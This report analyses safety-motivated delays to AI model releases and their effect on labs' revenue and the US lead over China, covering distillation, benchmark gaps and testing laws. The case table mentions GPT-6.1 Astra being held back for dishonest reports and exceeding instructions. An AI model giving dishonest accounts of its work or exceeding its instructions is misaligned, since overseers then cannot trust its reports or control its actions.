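In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic has now partly met that challenge, after the election. Amodei also wants a law because he thinks only a law can guarantee that every company complies. Enforcing cooperation in this way is the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma.

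### What is not yet known in early December

The training delay has several weeks left. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not publish the standard it has to meet. If training starts in January without an explanation of what improved, outsiders will have no way to tell whether the delay was for safety or was just a gap in the schedule.

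Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators, and they may be able to check whether the 14-day rule is being followed. None of them appears to have reported on it so far.

The commercial cost is also unknown. Anthropic has not published its fourth-quarter results or said which launches it delayed, so nobody can compare its sales before and after. A model whose pre-training starts in January would probably have been months from sale even without the six-week delay, so any lost revenue would appear later in 2027. By then, rivals will have had time to delay a model or to release one while Anthropic waits.

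## What the cases have in common and what they imply for the US lead over China

It is too early to know how much Anthropic's latest delays have hurt its competitive position, but most of the earlier delays are old enough to judge. Only a few of those did the delaying company much competitive harm, and nearly all the companies that gained were American. How much a delay would help China depends mainly on whether it also delays the next model and on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models.

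### The cases side by side

The table counts each window from the date when the developer could plausibly have released the model.

| Model | Window | Stated reason | Evidence that safety was the cause | Cost to the developer | Who gained | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Just under 9 months | Fake news, spam | Fairly strong | Almost none | Nobody commercially | |
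| LaMDA (2022) | About 10 months | Bias, invented facts, reputation | Mixed | Perhaps the lead in chatbots | OpenAI | With users, yes; in technology, no |
| First Claude (2022) | 6 to 12 months | Safety research, fear of a race | Moderate, mostly Anthropic's word | At most about $2 billion in yearly sales by the end of 2023 | OpenAI | With consumers, yes; with businesses, no |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | 7 months, of which caution explains 5 weeks to 3.5 months | Safety and alignment | Mixed | Small | Microsoft | No |
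| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Almost 6 months | Misuse | Mixed, since cost mattered too | Slower growth for one summer | Midjourney, Stability AI | For Midjourney, partly |
| Imagen (2022–23) | 17 months | Misuse, stereotypes | Moderate | Not measured | Other image generators | Unclear |
| Voice Engine (since 2022) | No general release | Impersonation | Strong | Voice-cloning sales, amount unknown | ElevenLabs | Yes |
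| Sora (2024) | Almost 10 months | Misinformation, impersonation | Mixed, since chips were short | Under 1% of revenue | Kuaishou | Partly |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 36 days, of which safety explains 18 to 22 | High-risk abilities | Fairly strong | About 7 million downloads | Chinese developers, slightly | Their lead did, mostly for other reasons |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | 63 days | Hacking | Strong, though chips were short | None visible | OpenAI, in government work | No sign of it |
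| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | 17 to 47 days | Dishonest reports, exceeding instructions | Strong, though these were also product defects | $90 million to $260 million, if it would have raised sales by 5% | Google, Anthropic | A few weeks at most |
| Unnamed Anthropic models (2026) | Not disclosed | Weak misuse classifiers | Fairly strong, with few details | Not yet known | Not yet known | |

### Which delays were expensive

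Delaying LaMDA, the first Claude and Voice Engine may have lost each developer a leading place in a market. All three models were new kinds of product at the time. So were GPT-2, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Sora, but the harm to their developers from delaying them was small or is unknown. Delaying GPT-4, Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and gpt-oss did no comparable harm. The first three were upgrades, and gpt-oss entered a market that already had many open-weight models.

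This fits the research on first movers, but it could also be chance. If the three damaging delays had been randomly distributed among the first 11 in the table, all three would have involved new kinds of product about one time in five.

A company that holds back a new kind of product usually has nothing else to sell in that market. In autumn 2022 Google had no public chatbot and Anthropic had no product at all. By contrast, OpenAI had ChatGPT while it finished GPT-4, and Anthropic kept selling Opus models while it restricted Mythos Preview. Only gpt-oss helps to show whether the harm from a delay depends more on the company having no alternative to sell or on customers not yet having found products they like. OpenAI had no other current open-weight model to offer, yet the delay did it little harm. That suggests the second factor matters more, but it is only one case.

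The length of the delay is just as hard to separate from novelty. Every new kind of product in the table had a delay of almost six months or longer, and every other model had one of less than four months, counting only the part of GPT-4's delay that was due to caution. The cases therefore can't show whether a six-week delay to a new kind of product would do little competitive harm. They do show that a long delay can do little harm, as with GPT-2 and Sora, which were each delayed nine or ten months.

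Ease of copying only partly explains whether holding back a model hurts a lab. Two students could rebuild GPT-2, but OpenAI had no sales to lose. OpenAI came close to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, but Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. Rivals probably do lasting harm only if they can offer something similar before customers have settled on a product, as happened with chatbots.

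### What is missing from the record

The sample has only twelve cases, and the companies decided which ones the public would hear about. Anthropic disclosed its 2022 delay only when it was about to sell Claude, and Amodei has still not named the models it held back in 2026. A company has little reason to announce that it lost its best customer by postponing a model for safety, so some delays that hurt the business may be missing. Many delays that did little commercial harm are probably missing too, because nobody outside the company noticed them. It is unclear which omission biases the sample more.

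Companies can also choose to wait when they have little to lose by it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it had a replacement on the way, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when it probably lacked the chips to serve everyone. A law that required the same wait for every model would also apply when companies had a lot to lose. The small losses from waiting in 2025 and 2026 are therefore a somewhat optimistic guide to the losses a law would cause.

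### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A Chinese model's lag is roughly the time since American models reached its score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had gone on sale seven and a half months earlier.

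The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the record of which models solved which tasks. This lets it place models that took different tests on the same scale. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance.

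People in the industry have also given estimates without publishing a method. In July 2026, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said China's AI industry was behind mainly because it lacked computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). DeepSeek's own researchers made a lower internal estimate in October, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Mowshowitz gave his estimate in *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model Moonshot AI released in July. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a separate Epoch comparison for hacking.

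| Source and date | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
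| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Li, July 2026 (Liang's estimate) | Chinese industry | 6 to 18 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The News International, October 2026 (DeepSeek's estimate) | DeepSeek's models | 3 to 6 months |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 percent. Strong models all do well on the older public tests, so their scores differ little, and developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

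This is also why reports of near-equality can be misleading. Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. Both figures measure differences in scores, and two models that both score above 90 percent on an easy test can still be half a year apart.

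Estimates of the gap also depend on their date, because the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again until the next one. Axios titled a 2026 article *China just erased America's AI lead* because Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

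Tests of hacking suggested a larger gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, took the assessment to mean a lag of about six months in hacking.

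The gap has been shrinking, at least for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the British institute's estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But American companies have released much stronger models since July. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's next flagship is late, so the gap may have widened again this autumn.

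### What six weeks does to a seven-month lead

These estimates mostly describe the public lead, the time by which released American models are ahead of released Chinese ones. The internal lead is the same gap between unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can measure it well. Delaying a release can change one lead without changing the other.

Suppose American labs finish a new model every three months, and Chinese labs match each one seven months after it is finished. Without a delay, each model also goes on sale seven months before China matches it. The table shows how that public lead changes if American labs wait six weeks, or about 1.4 months, before each release.

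| Public lead, in months | Only the first model waits | Every model waits, but training continues | Every model waits, and training of the next one waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Second model | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Third model | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Fourth model | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Fifth model | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

A single delay narrows the public lead for six weeks. After that, customers can buy everything they could have bought without the delay. The internal lead stays at seven months throughout, because the delay doesn't change when the lab finishes the model or when it can start on the next one.

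If the lab delays every release, the public lead stays about six weeks shorter than it would otherwise be. The loss does not grow, because the lab trains the next model while it tests the current one. But if the lab can't begin a model until it has released the previous one, the delays add up. By the fifth model the public lead is almost gone, and the internal lead shrinks too. A rule that requires testing before release would normally cause the fixed loss, while a rule that stops training could cause the growing one.

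Delaying only a model's release can still slow later work indirectly. Tests use some of the staff and chips that could train the next model, and lost sales leave less money for staff and chips. A delay also postpones what developers learn from users, as OpenAI did when it used ChatGPT conversations to improve GPT-4. The lost sales look small in the recent cases. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

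Six weeks may matter more in future than they did in 2023. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now", because progress has sped up. As progress speeds up, a lead of the same length represents a larger difference in ability, and so does each week that a company gives up.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview shows how much the two leads can differ. K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Fable 5 had gone on sale 37 days earlier, so that was Anthropic's lead by release date. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale. If Mythos Preview would also have outscored K3, which seems likely, Anthropic had been ahead for at least 100 days.

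### Models that nobody can copy yet

The example assumes that China's timetable stays the same when American companies delay a release. Distillation makes that doubtful, because it requires a model's answers, which outsiders can't get from an unreleased model without stealing it or gaining unauthorised access.

Let *p* be the share of an American delay that also delays Chinese developers. A six-week wait then shortens the public lead by 1.4 × (1 − *p*) months and lengthens the internal lead by 1.4 × *p* months. If *p* is zero, the public lead falls from seven months to 5.6, as before. If *p* is one half, the public lead falls to 6.3 months and the internal lead rises to 7.7. If Chinese developers depended completely on the newest American model, *p* would be one and the public lead would not change.

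The size of *p* is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a September 2026 advisory in which US authorities accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

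Chinese developers do distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one of them, a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Distillation is legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

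However, the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a model. DeepSeek's internal estimate is more useful. Its researchers thought that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag to nine months, from between three and six, which would mean that distillation shortened the lag by three to six months. They had less reason to exaggerate than Anthropic, which was arguing for tighter export controls when it blamed distillation for China's progress (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

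Recent delays in China suggest the same thing. Z.ai had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

But a delay to one American model has much less effect than a complete block, because older models and other companies' models stay on sale. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Chinese developers could still try to distil GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). So *p* is probably close to zero when one company waits alone,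 and higher when they all do. Even then it would be below one, since Chinese developers can learn from a model they can't query, as Kuaishou did from OpenAI's Sora videos.

### Would mandatory testing lose the lead?

Google and Anthropic in 2022 are the strongest examples of companies losing a market by waiting, and both lost to OpenAI. A law that required testing before release would have applied to OpenAI too. It would favor no American developer, except perhaps those best able to afford the tests, and it would remove the incentive to release first that creates the prisoner's dilemma. Losses to American rivals in the voluntary cases are therefore poor evidence of how much such a law would harm the country.

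Foreign companies could still gain if every American developer has to wait. They gained little from the voluntary delays themselves, but other American companies kept selling during those delays. Customers who wanted a video generator in 2024, for example, could buy one from Runway or Luma AI. If no American developer could release a new model, impatient customers would have to choose between an older American model and a foreign one, so a larger share of them might choose a Chinese product.

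They would have a strong reason to do so only if the Chinese product were better than the older American one. In general, that would require a wait longer than the lead. A six-week wait uses up about a fifth of a seven-month lead and a third of a four-month lead. A 90-day wait would leave about four months of the seven-month lead and one month of the four-month lead. The results in hacking suggest that Fedasiuk was wrong that the gap is almost gone, but if he were right, even a six-week wait would put a Chinese model ahead for a time.

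The added wait would usually be shorter than the testing period in the law, because developers already test their models and an outside evaluator could work during post-training. It could be longer if the regulator were understaffed. The government took 18 days to lift its order against Fable 5, a single model from a company eager to cooperate.

The public lead matters less for national security than for the market, because officials can use a model before the public can, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos Preview. The claim that testing would lose the lead is more persuasive when a law also limits training or the internal use of new models, because those limits can reduce the internal lead. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait is such a limit, since it applies to using a model to build its successors. The wait might also slow Chinese developers a little, but they can't distil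 an unreleased model with or without it.

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including model answers used for distillation, smuggled chips and stolen secrets. China could keep progressing on its own during an American slowdown, but some of what it gets from American companies would arrive later.

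Other American policies could affect the lead more than a few weeks of testing would. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to give Chinese companies access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times. Six extra months would be more than four times as long as a six-week test. The restrictions may cause a shorter delay, since Constantin reports that Moonshot is trying to rent computing power in Europe and that Z.ai has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips.
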